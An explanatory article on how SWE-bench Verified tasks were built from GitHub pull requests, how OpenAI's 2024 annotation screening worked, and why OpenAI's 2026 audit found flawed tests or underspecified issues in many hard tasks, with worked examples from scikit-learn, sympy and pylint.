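# Why SWE-bench Verified's 2024 human validation missed the task flaws OpenAI found in 2026

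## How a SWE-bench task is built and graded

SWE-bench is a benchmark that measures whether an AI system can repair real software. Each task consists of a bug report or feature request from an established open-source project, together with the project's code as it stood at the time. The system changes the code, and the change counts as a solution if it passes automated tests. Researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago released the benchmark in 2023. In August 2024 OpenAI published a smaller edition called SWE-bench Verified, made up of 500 tasks that had passed a screening by professional software developers. AI companies soon routinely quoted scores on it when they released new models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting those scores, partly because an audit of 138 of the harder tasks had found serious flaws in more than half of them. Most were of a kind that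 OpenAI had told the developers to look for in 2024. The flaws came from the way the researchers made the tasks in 2023.

SWE-bench tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Each project keeps its code in a repository. Anyone who finds a bug or wants a feature can open an issue, a short post describing it. A programmer who has a solution submits a pull request (PR), a set of proposed changes to the code. The project's maintainers discuss the PR, often ask for revisions, and either merge it into the code or reject it. A good PR also includes tests, which are small programs that run the code and check that it now behaves as intended.

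### From pull request to task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *SWE-bench* from problems that programmers had already solved. They collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories, including the web framework Django and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. A script kept a pull request only if the maintainers had merged it, its text or commit messages linked it to an issue (with a phrase such as "fixes #24"), and it changed at least one file with a word like "test" in its path.

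The script then split each remaining PR in two, again by file path. Changes to test files became the test patch, which is later used to grade other solutions. All other changes became the gold patch, the reference solution. The title and body of the linked issue became the issue text. If a PR resolved several issues, the script was meant to join their texts. Earlier comments on the issue went into a separate field that the researchers left out of their experiments.

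Next, the researchers installed the old code for each candidate, added the test patch and ran the tests, then added the gold patch and ran them again. They discarded a candidate if any step crashed or if no test went from failing to passing. About half of the candidates failed at the installing and running stage alone.

| What remained after each step | All 12 repositories | Django | scikit-learn |
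|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests collected | 93,139 | 16,914 | 15,159 |
| Merged, linked to an issue, with test changes | 11,407 | 2,880 | 1,169 |
| Passed the trial run | 2,294 | 850 | 229 |

Another filter in the trial run is directly relevant to the flaws found later. Jimenez and colleagues noted that a test might call a function that the gold patch had introduced under a name no outsider could guess, which may make the task impossible even for a human developer. They therefore searched the log of the first run, before the gold patch was applied, for ImportError and AttributeError. These Python errors typically appear when code refers to a name that does not exist yet, and any task whose log contained either one was discarded.

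This check catches little besides missing names. If a test checks the wording of an error message, the first run produces an ordinary test failure, which looks the same as a fair test failing on unrepaired code. People set up the software environments by hand, but the selection was automatic, and nobody checked whether each issue matched its tests.

### One grading run

The solver, whether a model or a person, receives the issue text and the old code but doesn't see the gold patch or the tests. It may edit any part of the code and submits its edits as a patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove.

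The grading script restores the repository to its state before the original PR, installs it, and applies the test patch and then the solver's patch. It runs every test file that the test patch touches and compares the results with two lists saved from the trial run. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed before the gold patch and passed after it, so they are used to check whether the solver fixed the issue. The PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both times and are used to check that the fix didn't break anything else. The solver succeeds only if every test on both lists passes, and a test that doesn't run counts as failed.

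Jimenez and colleagues found that the median task has a 140-word issue text, a gold patch that changes about 15 lines in a single function, and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests, but only one FAIL_TO_PASS test to check the fix. Because the headline score gives no partial credit, one unfair line in that test makes the whole task unfair.

### Where hidden requirements come from

The 2023 paper lists as one of the benchmark's strengths that "models can generate novel solutions that may deviate from the reference PR". But a novel solution passes only if the tests allow for it, and the programmers who wrote the tests were checking their own fix and had no reason to allow for others. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a 2026 review of a successor benchmark, traces the problem to how such tests are written. Maintainers and contributors settle the details of a change in long exchanges,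 and they write tests to confirm that change, not to set a general standard for solving the issue.

The solver sees none of that discussion, partly because Jimenez and colleagues kept later comments out of the task to avoid leaking the solution. That is a sound reason, but those comments may contain the only record of a decision that the tests enforce.

The result can be a hidden requirement, which is something the tests demand that the issue text does not state and that a competent developer could reasonably do differently. The second condition is needed because no issue text states everything. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a good task from sympy, a Python library for algebra. A user reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The test calls `kernS` with that input and checks that it returns the matching expression. The user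 never said what the function should return, but no sensible developer would have it return anything else, so the requirement is not hidden.

Hidden requirements take two main forms, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example of each. One is a narrow test, which enforces a particular implementation and so rejects other correct solutions. In the task pylint-4551, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue text never mentions. A solver who produces the right behaviour with a differently named function fails, because the test file stops with an ImportError before any test can run. According to the SWE-bench paper, the 2023 filter searched for this error, so it should have excluded the task.

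A wide test checks behaviour that the issue text doesn't describe. The PR behind sympy-18199 fixed three separately reported faults in one function, and its tests cover all three, but the task's issue text describes only the last. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described fault but failed on the other two. The script should have joined the three issue texts, so this task, too, was not built as described.

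### A worked example: scikit-learn-14520

Scikit-learn's `TfidfVectorizer` turns documents into tables of word weights. Its `transform` method accepted a `copy` argument, which should let the user choose whether the method works on a copy of the data. A user noticed that the argument had no effect because the method always used `False`. The resulting issue, titled "Copy param ignored in TfidfVectorizer", consists of links to the two relevant lines, a few words of explanation, and the question "Is there anything I am missing?"

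The most obvious fix for this is to make the argument work by replacing the fixed `False` with whatever the user passed in. A developer could also sensibly leave the code alone and correct the documentation, or retire the argument and warn anyone still using it. The maintainers chose to retire it. The one test that OpenAI reproduces from their PR calls `transform` with `copy=True` and requires a Python `DeprecationWarning` whose text begins "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22" and continues with a notice that backward compatibility will end in version 0.24.

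So a developer who makes the argument work, as the issue seems to ask, fails, and so does one who corrects the documentation. Even a developer who guesses that the maintainers wanted a deprecation will almost certainly fail, because the wording has to match what the maintainers settled on in the PR discussion.

Someone who knew the project well could have worked out parts of the message. The *Version 0.22* release notes for scikit-learn state a general policy of phasing out public features over two minor versions, so a feature deprecated in 0.22 would be removed in 0.24. No policy determined the exact wording, however. The warning type was not a fixed convention either, because the same release notes announce that scikit-learn was switching its deprecations from `DeprecationWarning` to `FutureWarning`. A solver who used `FutureWarning` would have failed this test even with the right wording.

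The test in this example is both wide, because it requires a deprecation that the user did not request, and narrow, because it accepts only one phrasing. The example can also be read as a fine test paired with an issue text that is too vague. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, which guided the 2024 screening, uses this task, scikit-learn-14520, to illustrate both a vague issue and a badly scoped test. Either problem was enough to disqualify a task.

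The flaw is a mismatch between the issue text and the test, so it could be resolved by adding the required warning to the issue text or by loosening the test. Which one a reviewer blames depends on which one they treat as fixed. OpenAI shifted the blame in this way when it renamed its categories in 2026. Narrow tests became "overly strict tests", but wide tests became "underspecified prompts", which attributes to the task description a fault previously attributed to the tests.

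The two labels are not always interchangeable, though. The issue text of pylint-4551 clearly describes the output the user wants, and someone who read only that text would find nothing wrong. The task is unfair because its test file imports a name that a solver had no way to learn.

### What was known before the screening

OpenAI already knew about this kind of flaw in 2024. Its announcement that year lists over-specific tests and underspecified issues among the original benchmark's weaknesses, works through scikit-learn-14520 as an example, and presents the screening as the response. The annotators' instructions use the same example, so OpenAI must have diagnosed the task before giving it to them. The instructions also warn generally about tests that rely on a function name or an error message missing from the issue text. OpenAI credits Tao Lin with first pointing out many of the problems.

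The name filter of 2023 was an early automatic attempt to remove hidden requirements. The SWE-bench team made another when it picked 300 simpler tasks for a cheaper edition, SWE-bench Lite, and excluded tasks whose tests check error messages, according to the selection rules on the SWE-bench website. By the summer of 2024, *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) had classified those 300 tasks by hand and judged that 10.0% still gave the solver too little information. Its examples include functions that must have an unstated name and error messages that must match an unstated string, and it notes that such tasks remained despite the claim that the filter had removed them.

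### The opposite error

Tests can also be so weak that an incomplete or wrong patch passes. OpenAI classifies these "low-coverage tests" separately from strict tests and underspecified prompts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied a related problem in *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It asked reviewers for a maintainer's verdict on patches that had passed the automated grading, and found that many would not be merged.

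METR assumed that maintainers would also have rejected any patch that failed the grading, and called this assumption fairly reasonable. It looks doubtful for pylint-4551, where a maintainer might accept a different function name. It is easier to defend for scikit-learn-14520, because the maintainers had decided to retire the argument and might well have declined a patch that made it work. But a solver who has only the issue text cannot know about that decision, and a fair test has to accept any reasonable reading of the text. A patch can therefore be correct for the task even if it isn't what the maintainers wanted.

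OpenAI's 2024 question about tests was meant to catch wrongful rejection, the same error its 2026 audit reported. Wrongful rejection lowers scores, while weak tests raise them, and it matters more as models improve. Claude 2, the best model in the 2023 paper, resolved 1.96% of the 2,294 tasks, so a few hundred impossible ones would have made little difference to its score. OpenAI noted that by February 2026 the best reported result on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, which leaves about 95 of the 500 tasks unsolved. Every task with a hidden requirement is likely to be among them, unless a model guesses the hidden detail or remembers it from training.

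## How the 2024 annotators screened tasks

OpenAI started the screening because it suspected that SWE-bench underestimated AI models' abilities. It used the benchmark as one measure of how well a model could do software work on its own under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. Even a very capable model fails an impossible task, so a benchmark with many such tasks could cause OpenAI to miss an ability it was trying to track.

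### The annotators

OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks by hand, with high confidence in their answers. These tasks served as onboarding tests that every prospective annotator had to pass, and OpenAI gave each candidate detailed feedback during training.

The campaign involved 93 developers with Python experience. They did not have to know Django, sympy or the other projects beforehand, but they had time to get to know each codebase they worked on. In its 2026 account, OpenAI called them "expert software engineers", which fits their programming experience better than their knowledge of the projects.

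The annotators screened a random sample of 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench, leaving about a quarter of the benchmark unscreened. Three developers labelled each task separately, for a total of 5,097 completed forms, or about 55 per developer.

### The form, step by step

At the top of the form, OpenAI gave the URL of the pull request and asked annotators to open it in a separate tab and familiarise themselves with it and the relevant parts of the code. Annotators could therefore see the maintainers' solution before reading the problem.

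Annotators then had to imagine that they were experienced engineers with the issue text, the whole codebase and nobody to ask for clarification, and judge whether this was enough for a meaningful attempt at a solution. OpenAI told them not to click on external links or read the discussion below the issue, because the solver would see neither. It later added that they should assume embedded images would be visible. The ban did not mention the discussion on the PR page, which the annotators had just opened. For scikit-learn-14520, the maintainers settled the wording of the warning that the test requires in that discussion.

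Annotators labelled the issue text before they saw the gold patch and the test patch, which appeared together. They were then asked whether all reasonable solutions to the issue should pass the tests. Both questions had four possible answers, and OpenAI attached an example task to each.

| Severity label | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a successful solution requires (pylint-5201) | All possible solutions would pass (sympy-13574) |
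| 1 | There are blanks to fill in, but the issue has a sensible interpretation (sympy-18030) | Most correct solutions would pass, but some unusual ones might fail (scikit-learn-12471) |
| 2 | The issue is vague, and it is unclear what success would look like (scikit-learn-14520) | Some perfectly reasonable solutions might fail (sympy-17022) |
| 3 | The request is almost impossible to understand without more information (pylint-5743) | The tests are too narrow or too broad, or look for something other than the issue describes (scikit-learn-14520) |

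A label of 2 removed a task and a label of 1 did not. If an annotator thought of a correct solution that would fail the tests, the task's removal could therefore depend on whether the annotator considered that solution "unusual" or "perfectly reasonable".

Annotators had to explain both labels in at least 100 characters, roughly one long sentence. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025), a study of automated labelling, measured the explanations for 110 of the tasks and found that they were typically longer, at 67 words for the issue text and 58 for the tests. One of the shorter explanations is for the fair `kernS` task from sympy. The annotator gave its test a 0, noted that it uses exactly the input from the issue, and added, "It will cover all possible solutions."

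Annotators could complete the form just by reading. OpenAI did not ask them to write an alternative solution, run the tests, or look at what models had submitted. They had to judge from the two patches whether a solution that nobody had written yet would fail the tests.

In the last part of the form, annotators first estimated how long an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours with the codebase would need to understand the problem and write a solution. If the issue text was too vague to act on, they were to assume that someone had clarified what was wanted but not how to achieve it. The estimate therefore describes an idealised version of the task, so a very unfair task could still be rated a 15-minute fix.

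Annotators then answered yes or no to whether there was any other major reason not to use the task. OpenAI's example is tests that a solver could easily game, so that a wrong solution would pass. Finally, annotators rated their overall confidence in their answers from 1 to 5. The published filter rule did not use this rating, so answers given with low confidence could keep a task in the dataset just as well as answers given with high confidence.

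### What OpenAI told annotators to look for

The instructions for the test question appear under the heading "False Negatives", which refers to correct solutions that the grading rejects. OpenAI's general rule was that tests must not rely on any detail missing from the issue text.

It also described the most common violation of this rule, in which tests rely on a function, variable name or error message that the gold patch introduced and the issue text omits or gives differently. OpenAI asked annotators to check carefully for such discrepancies.

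The annotators had received this specific warning, which exactly describes pylint-4551 and its unmentioned function, but the task still ended up in SWE-bench Verified.

The annotators had no comparable warning about pull requests that fix several issues at once. OpenAI told them that each issue came with a PR solving "the issue described" and did not mention that one PR might resolve several. The closest guidance was a remark in the introduction that suitable tests "do not test any other unrelated functionality" and the word "broad" in the description of label 3.

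An annotator who applied the general rule strictly would still have rejected sympy-18199, the task whose tests cover three faults although its issue text describes only one. Annotators could also have noticed the mismatch from the PR page, which they opened first. Its description lists the three issue numbers on consecutive lines, as OpenAI's 2026 account shows. But all three faults are in the same function, `nthroot_mod`, so an annotator looking for "unrelated functionality" could easily have decided that tests of the other two faults were related enough.

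The wording of the labels may also have confused some annotators. Label 0 meant that the tests "perfectly cover all possible solutions". OpenAI was asking whether the tests would accept correct solutions, but programmers normally use "coverage" for how much of the code the tests exercise, and good coverage in that sense helps to catch wrong solutions. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a Zhejiang University study that reuses the 2024 labels, mixes the two meanings, calling the question "test coverage assessment" and explaining that insufficient coverage may let incorrect solutions pass. An annotator who read the question that way could have given a very strict test a 0. However, the surrounding instructions make OpenAI's meaning plain, and there is no direct evidence that annotators misread it.

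### From three labels to one decision

OpenAI took the highest of the three annotators' labels for the issue text and did the same for the tests. It removed a task if either result was 2 or 3, or if an annotator had reported another major issue. Test labels of 0, 1 and 2 were therefore enough to remove a task, but labels of 1, 1 and 1 were not, even though all three annotators had accepted that some correct solutions might fail.

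One annotator could therefore remove a task that the other two would have kept. Oliva and colleagues write that a moderator resolved disagreements, but OpenAI's description doesn't mention a moderator.

The filter removed 68.3% of the tasks (about 1,160), which left about 539. Annotators had flagged the issue text in 38.3% of all tasks (about 651) and the tests in 61.1% (about 1,038).

The two problems often occurred together. Their percentages add up to 99.4%, but only 68.3% of tasks were removed, so annotators must have flagged at least 31.1% of all tasks for both. At least four in five tasks with a flagged issue text therefore also had flagged tests, as one would expect if the issue text and tests didn't match.

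OpenAI chose 500 of the roughly 539 remaining tasks. It included as many as possible of those estimated to take more than an hour to solve, then picked the rest at random. This left out about 39 tasks in which nobody had found a serious fault.

### What the labels caught

The annotators did find many tests of the kind OpenAI had described. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, searched the published labels for clear examples of overly strict tests. They found 112 tasks outside SWE-bench Verified for which all three annotators had said that the tests might reject valid solutions, rated the issue text as clear, and reported no other major problem. The annotators cannot simply have been reacting to a confusing bug report in these cases.

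Aggarwal and Hu then gave the issue texts and tests to two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and prompted them to look for unstated requirements. They had reserved 67 of the 112 tasks for the final trial, and both models flagged the tests in 65 of those 67. This second reading largely supports the unanimous objections.

Unanimous approval is less reliable, according to *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*. The Zhejiang researchers started from the roughly 660 tasks whose tests all three annotators had labelled 0 or 1. Two of the researchers reread the tasks and discarded 148, more than a fifth, either because the tests expected an exact error message that the issue text did not contain or because the two could not agree. OpenAI had named the main reason in the instructions. The 660 include tasks that OpenAI removed because of their issue text, so 148 is not a count of flawed tasks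 in SWE-bench Verified.

In the study, similar tests in two Django tasks received opposite labels. The issue in django-15869 is a request to retire the template filter `length_is`. The test requires a deprecation warning with an exact message that isn't in the issue text, much like the test in scikit-learn-14520. The annotators judged the django-15869 test inadequate.

The other task concerns commands that developers type into a terminal. A user noticed that omitting a subcommand's argument produced a stack trace (debugging output) rather than a readable usage message. The test instead enters the word "twelve" where a number belongs and expects an error line ending in "invalid int value: 'twelve'". The Zhejiang researchers consider the annotators' acceptance of this test a typical labelling error.

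The annotators have a good defence here. Django builds these commands on `argparse`, a standard Python module that generates that line automatically once the subcommand has the right settings. The issue text explains that the settings are not being passed on. A developer who passes them on gets the expected message without choosing its wording, and so can meet the requirement even though the issue doesn't state it. If other tasks among the 148 are like this one, the count overstates how many mistakes the annotators made.

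The same caution applies to the issue texts. The Zhejiang researchers discarded 34 tasks that all three annotators had called well specified, mainly because key information was available only through external links. Their example is matplotlib-25859, in which a user asks about the "`False, 1` parameters" in code that appears only as an embedded image. Annotators who accepted this issue may have been following OpenAI's later instruction to assume that such images would be visible.

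### Why OpenAI trusted the result

OpenAI used the highest of the annotators' labels because, it argued, an annotator can easily miss a problem. It considered this filter "likely to be overzealous", since one annotator's mistaken objection would remove a good task, but accepted that to have high confidence that the remaining tasks were feasible.

Having three annotators review each task helps catch flaws that one person might overlook. If each independently had a 50% chance of noticing a flaw, all three would miss it only one time in eight. The protection is much weaker if annotators tend to miss the same things. All three used the same form and could see the maintainers' solution, and nobody asked them to try a different one.

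OpenAI also tested its model GPT-4o on the new task set with several scaffolds, which are programs that let a model search and edit a codebase. With Agentless, the best-performing scaffold, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% of the original SWE-bench. Scores depend heavily on the scaffold. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that GPT-4o solved only 23% of the same 500 tasks with a scaffold called SWE-agent. But OpenAI used Agentless for both of its scores, so the scaffold does not explain the doubling.

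Easier tasks might. The annotators' difficulty estimates for the 1,699 tasks, which *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024) lists, and those for the final 500, which Brand and Denain report, show a clear shift:

| Estimated time to solve | 1,699 annotated tasks | 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 24.5% | 39% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 53.3% | 52% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19.4% | 8% |
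| Over 4 hours | 2.8% | under 1% (three tasks) |

Annotators estimated that about 377 of the tasks they reviewed would take more than an hour. Only 45 of these are in the final 500, although OpenAI kept as many as it could. The filter removed a much larger share of long tasks than of short ones.

OpenAI therefore compared scores within each difficulty level, averaged over all the scaffolds. Scores rose within the levels, most clearly in the two easiest, which contain most of the tasks. They would have stayed the same if SWE-bench Verified had merely contained more easy tasks. Scores on the simpler SWE-bench Lite did not rise within levels. This is good evidence that the annotators had removed tasks that were harder to pass than the amount of programming they required would suggest.

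The two GPT-4o scores also allow a rough estimate of its success rate on the removed tasks. If the 1,699 tasks are typical of SWE-bench and the final 500 are typical of the 539 that passed screening, a 33.2% success rate on that third accounts for about 10.5 of the 16 percentage points that GPT-4o scored on the whole benchmark. The other 5.5 points come from the removed tasks, so GPT-4o solved about 8% of them, roughly a quarter of its rate on the tasks the annotators kept. Its success on some removed tasks also supports OpenAI's suspicion that the screening had thrown out usable ones.

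But a higher score shows only that the removed tasks were worse than the ones that stayed, not how many unfair tasks stayed. The score would also have risen if the annotators had caught most of the unfair tasks and missed a hundred. GPT-4o failed about 334 of the 500 tasks, and among so many failures an impossible task looked no different from one that was merely too hard for the model.

Outside researchers also relied on the screening. Brand and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in June 2025, were confident that the share of flawed tasks was relatively low. Their main reason was that three independent annotators had assessed every task with a detailed rubric.

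## How the 2026 audit was run and what it counted

In 2024, GPT-4o failed two-thirds of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 the best models failed fewer than a fifth, and their scores had almost stopped rising. OpenAI reported that scores had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, and asked whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models or flaws in the tasks.

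### What prompted the audit

The two scores come from different companies. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives a score of 74.9% for GPT-5 in August 2025. The 80.9% belongs to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, as Kanchwala reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5* (2025). All of the improvement therefore came in the first four months, and the record did not rise again before the audit appeared.

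The scores are not strictly comparable because testers leave out different numbers of tasks. OpenAI excluded 23 of the 500 tasks from GPT-5's score because the tasks' solutions did not run reliably on its machines. On all 500, GPT-5 would have scored between 71% and 76%, depending on how many of those 23 it solved. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes evaluations on 484 tasks. These exclusions may explain some of the small differences between leading models' scores.

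OpenAI had also noticed its newer model GPT-5.2 solving tasks that looked impossible. OpenAI research vice-president Mia Glaese and researcher Olivia Watkins discussed this in *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a Latent Space podcast episode released with the audit. The team had found details in GPT-5.2's written reasoning that the tests required but the task never stated. Glaese said this had triggered an investigation of contamination, meaning a model's exposure to the benchmark's problems or solutions during training.

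It is less clear that GPT-5.2 triggered the review of the tasks themselves. Watkins recalled that when the model came out, colleagues found it solving problems from a set that should have been very hard without contamination, which suggests OpenAI had already identified that set. The use of o3 to select the tasks also hints that the review began before GPT-5.2 came out, since GPT-5 had overtaken o3 by August 2025.

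### Choosing the 138 tasks

OpenAI selected the 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 independent runs. Repeated runs separate tasks that o3 failed once by bad luck from tasks it kept failing. They also bring in tasks with a hidden requirement that o3 sometimes guessed correctly.

OpenAI does not say how many successes out of 64 counted as consistent. On the podcast, Glaese spoke of problems that no model was seen to solve, a much stricter description. The published scores give a rough idea of how hard the audited tasks were. OpenAI reported that o3 solved 69.1% of 477 tasks, or about 330. But at least 339 of the 477 were outside the audit, so if the 64 runs went about as well as the published one, o3 must sometimes have failed tasks that OpenAI counted as consistently solved. If it passed 90% of the unaudited tasks, it passed less than 20% of the audited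 ones.

This is a good way to find unfair tests, because tasks with hidden requirements should be concentrated among a strong model's failures. For the same reason, the 138 tasks are not a representative sample of the 500, and the share of flawed tasks among them is a poor guide to the share among the rest.

The method also misses tasks with hidden requirements if o3 reliably guessed the missing details or had memorized them in training. It can miss tasks with weak tests too, because those are likely to count as solved.

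### Six reviewers and a second check

At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, twice as many as in 2024. That makes at least 828 reviews in total, compared with 5,097 in the 2024 screening. If an engineer flagged a problem, another team checked it.

Six reviewers are less likely to miss a flaw, and the second team, which the 2024 screening lacked, can reject mistaken objections. But that team rechecked only what had been flagged, and OpenAI mentions no second look at tasks that all the reviewers had passed.

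It also doesn't report how many flags the additional team rejected, which would help show how reliable the first round was. If the team rejected half, the engineers were quick to flag problems and the recheck was essential. If it rejected almost none, either the engineers were very accurate or the recheck was lenient.

Unlike the 2024 annotators, the engineers probably saw models' attempted solutions, but the evidence for this is thin. Watkins told Latent Space that she believed the reviewers could compare the models' solutions with the reference, and added that other people had done most of the work. OpenAI's written account doesn't list what the reviewers saw and includes no instructions or rating form.

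In July 2026, OpenAI gave more detail about its audit of SWE-bench Pro, the successor benchmark. For each task, five engineers first formed a judgement from the task description, the tests and the gold patch, and only then used an automated analysis or a record of a model's attempt as supporting context. OpenAI calls the two audits similar, but the February reviewers may not have worked in the same order.

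The order matters because reviewers who know that a strong model keeps failing a task have a reason to suspect the task. That suspicion can help them find a real flaw, but it can also make a hard task look unfair. Glaese said the audit was meant to find out whether the problems were fundamentally wrong or the models were just not smart enough.

Judging by OpenAI's description, the 2026 audit set a higher standard for a flaw than the 2024 validation did. OpenAI describes the flagged tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human to solve". In 2024 it was enough that some perfectly reasonable solutions might fail the tests. A task that fits the 2026 description because of its tests should therefore have received at least a 2 from the 2024 annotators. But OpenAI may have written the description after the review, and the engineers may have used a looser definition.

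### The counts

OpenAI published only percentages. The notes to the Latent Space episode give counts of 49 narrow tests and 26 wide tests, and the other counts can be calculated from these figures.

| Result of the audit | Tasks | Share of the 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Wide tests | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other flaws | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
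| All flagged tasks | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |
| Audited, no confirmed flaw | 56 | 40.6% | 11.2% |
| Not audited | 362 | | 72.4% |

Narrow tests, the problem that the 2024 instructions had described in most detail, make up 60% of the flagged tasks.

The counts for the three categories add up to the total of 82, so OpenAI must have put each flagged task in only one category. But a task can fit more than one. The test in scikit-learn-14520 is both narrow and wide, and the engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro often chose several labels for one task. The total is therefore more reliable than the split between narrow and wide.

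### What the 59.4% means

The 82 flagged tasks are 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks and 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If the flags are right, the second figure is a minimum, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. If one in ten of those had a similar flaw, the total would rise to about 118 tasks, or 24% of the benchmark.

It is easy to miss that the audit's percentage covers only the tasks it examined. theorydelta's *SWE-bench Verified abandoned after audit found 59% test flaws*, an online guide for developers, states that the audit found material issues in 59.4% of problems, which reads like a figure for the entire benchmark. If it were, 297 tasks would have material issues, and Claude Opus 4.5, which failed only about 95 tasks, would have had to pass some 200 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible.

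Latent Space makes a different mistake in its notes, saying that more than 60% of "remaining problems" are unsolvable. The correct figure is slightly below 60% of the 138 tasks that o3 had trouble with, and newer models had already solved some of those tasks. Aggarwal and Hu give the denominator correctly.

OpenAI reported its two audits differently. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, an automated filter picked out 286 of 731 tasks, and human reviewers judged 249 of them broken. That is 87% of the tasks they reviewed, but OpenAI reported it as 34.1% of the benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported 59.4%, which is the share of reviewed tasks and equals 16.4% of the benchmark. Readers who compare 59.4% with 34.1% will wrongly conclude that the older benchmark came out worse.

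Even 16.4% is a large share for a benchmark on which the leading models score around 80%. If nobody could fairly pass any of the 82 tasks, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time. According to Latent Space, SWE-bench's creators put the ceiling at 87% to 95%, which implies only 25 to 65 impossible tasks. The two estimates are consistent if some of the 82 tasks are very difficult rather than impossible, since a solver may occasionally guess an unstated detail. Watkins declined to name a ceiling when the podcast's host asked.

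### Two descriptions of the same figure

OpenAI says in its opening summary that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks have flawed tests that reject correct solutions. In its detailed account, however, it describes the 59.4% as tasks with material issues in "test design and/or problem description".

The second description is broader because it could include a task with fair tests but an issue text too vague to work from. The breakdown fits this description better. Narrow and wide tests account for 75 tasks, or 54.3% of those audited. OpenAI says only that the other seven did not fit well into its categories, and some of them may have no unfair tests. Counting only the 75 would lower the minimum for the whole benchmark from 16.4% to 15.0%.

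The difference is small, but it affects conclusions about the 2024 screening. Annotators would have missed a flaw in the description on one question of the form and a flaw in the tests on another. The seven unexplained tasks cannot be assigned to either question.

### The unpublished list

OpenAI's February account doesn't list the 138 tasks it audited or the 82 it flagged. It names pylint-4551, sympy-18199 and django-14725 as examples of tasks with requirements that the issue text doesn't state. At least 79 flagged tasks remain unidentified.

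OpenAI had disclosed more in the past. In 2024 it released all its annotations, including those for tasks it had removed, and its GPT-5 announcement lists all 23 omitted tasks by name.

Researchers have had to work around the gap. Aggarwal and Hu needed examples of unfair tests for their November 2026 study and described labelled tasks as scarce. They took their examples from the 2024 annotations and a repaired edition of SWE-bench Pro, and used none of the audit's flags.

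Without the list, outsiders cannot check whether the flags are right. They also cannot look up the 82 tasks in the 2024 data to see how many annotators gave the tests a 1, how confident they were, or whether anyone mentioned the flaw in a written explanation. That comparison would be the most direct evidence of why the screening missed these tasks, but it is currently possible only for the few tasks OpenAI named.

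### The two reviews side by side

The details of the 2024 screening in this table come from OpenAI's announcement and its annotation instructions.

| | 2024 screening | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks covered | 1,699 of the 2,294 in SWE-bench | 138 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified |
| How chosen | At random | Tasks that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs |
| Reviewers per task | Three | At least six |
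| Material seen | Pull request, codebase, issue text, gold patch and test patch; no attempted solutions | No full list published; probably included models' attempted solutions |
| Rule for a flag | Any one annotator gave the issue text or the tests a 2 or 3, or reported another major issue | Any one engineer could raise a flag; OpenAI counted "material issues" but published no rating scale |
| Re-verification | None described | An additional team rechecked flagged problems |
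| Results for each task | Published in full | Unpublished, apart from a few examples |

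## Three flawed tasks that passed the screening

OpenAI's 2026 account describes three tasks, pylint-4551, sympy-18199 and django-14725, in enough detail to follow them through both reviews. Because all three passed the 2024 filter, the annotators must have labelled both the issue text and the tests 0 or 1, and reported no other major problem, on all nine forms they completed for these tasks.

It is unknown whether the annotators overlooked the hidden requirements or noticed them and judged them minor. A label of 0 for the tests would suggest they overlooked the requirement, while a 1 with an explanation that mentions it would suggest they judged it minor. OpenAI released the labels and explanations in 2024, but its 2026 account doesn't quote them for any of the three tasks. It is still possible to work out what the annotators saw and which labels they should have given.

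### pylint-4551: two unstated function names

Pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors, comes with a tool called pyreverse, which draws a diagram of a program's classes and their attributes. A user noticed that pyreverse ignored type hints, which state what type a value should have. In the user's example, an attribute gets its value from a parameter written `a: str = None`. The hint `str` means that `a` should be text, and the default is `None`, Python's value for "nothing". The user wanted the diagram to show "something like" `a : String`.

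A developer could do this by reading the type hint wherever pyreverse already works out an attribute's type, and printing it in the box. Anyone could check the result by running pyreverse on the example and looking at the diagram, without knowing the names of any new functions. After the maintainers merged their own solution, a user commented under *Use Python type hints for UML generation* that the case from the original post seemed to work.

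The tests do depend on those names. Near the top of the test file is this line:

`from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node`

OpenAI points out that the issue text omits the name `get_annotation`. The text also omits `infer_node`, which appears to be new in the PR too. A solver therefore has to guess both names and put both functions in the right file. OpenAI's error log shows only `get_annotation` because Python stops at the first name it cannot find.

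The failed import also blocks tests that have nothing to do with type hints. A 2021 copy of Pylint's test file contains 18 test cases, and four of them check only whether pyreverse correctly classifies names as public, private, protected or special. A solver who chooses a different function name also fails these four. In the 2023 trial run, the import would also have failed before the gold patch was applied, so these four cases probably ended up on the FAIL_TO_PASS list even though they don't test the fix.

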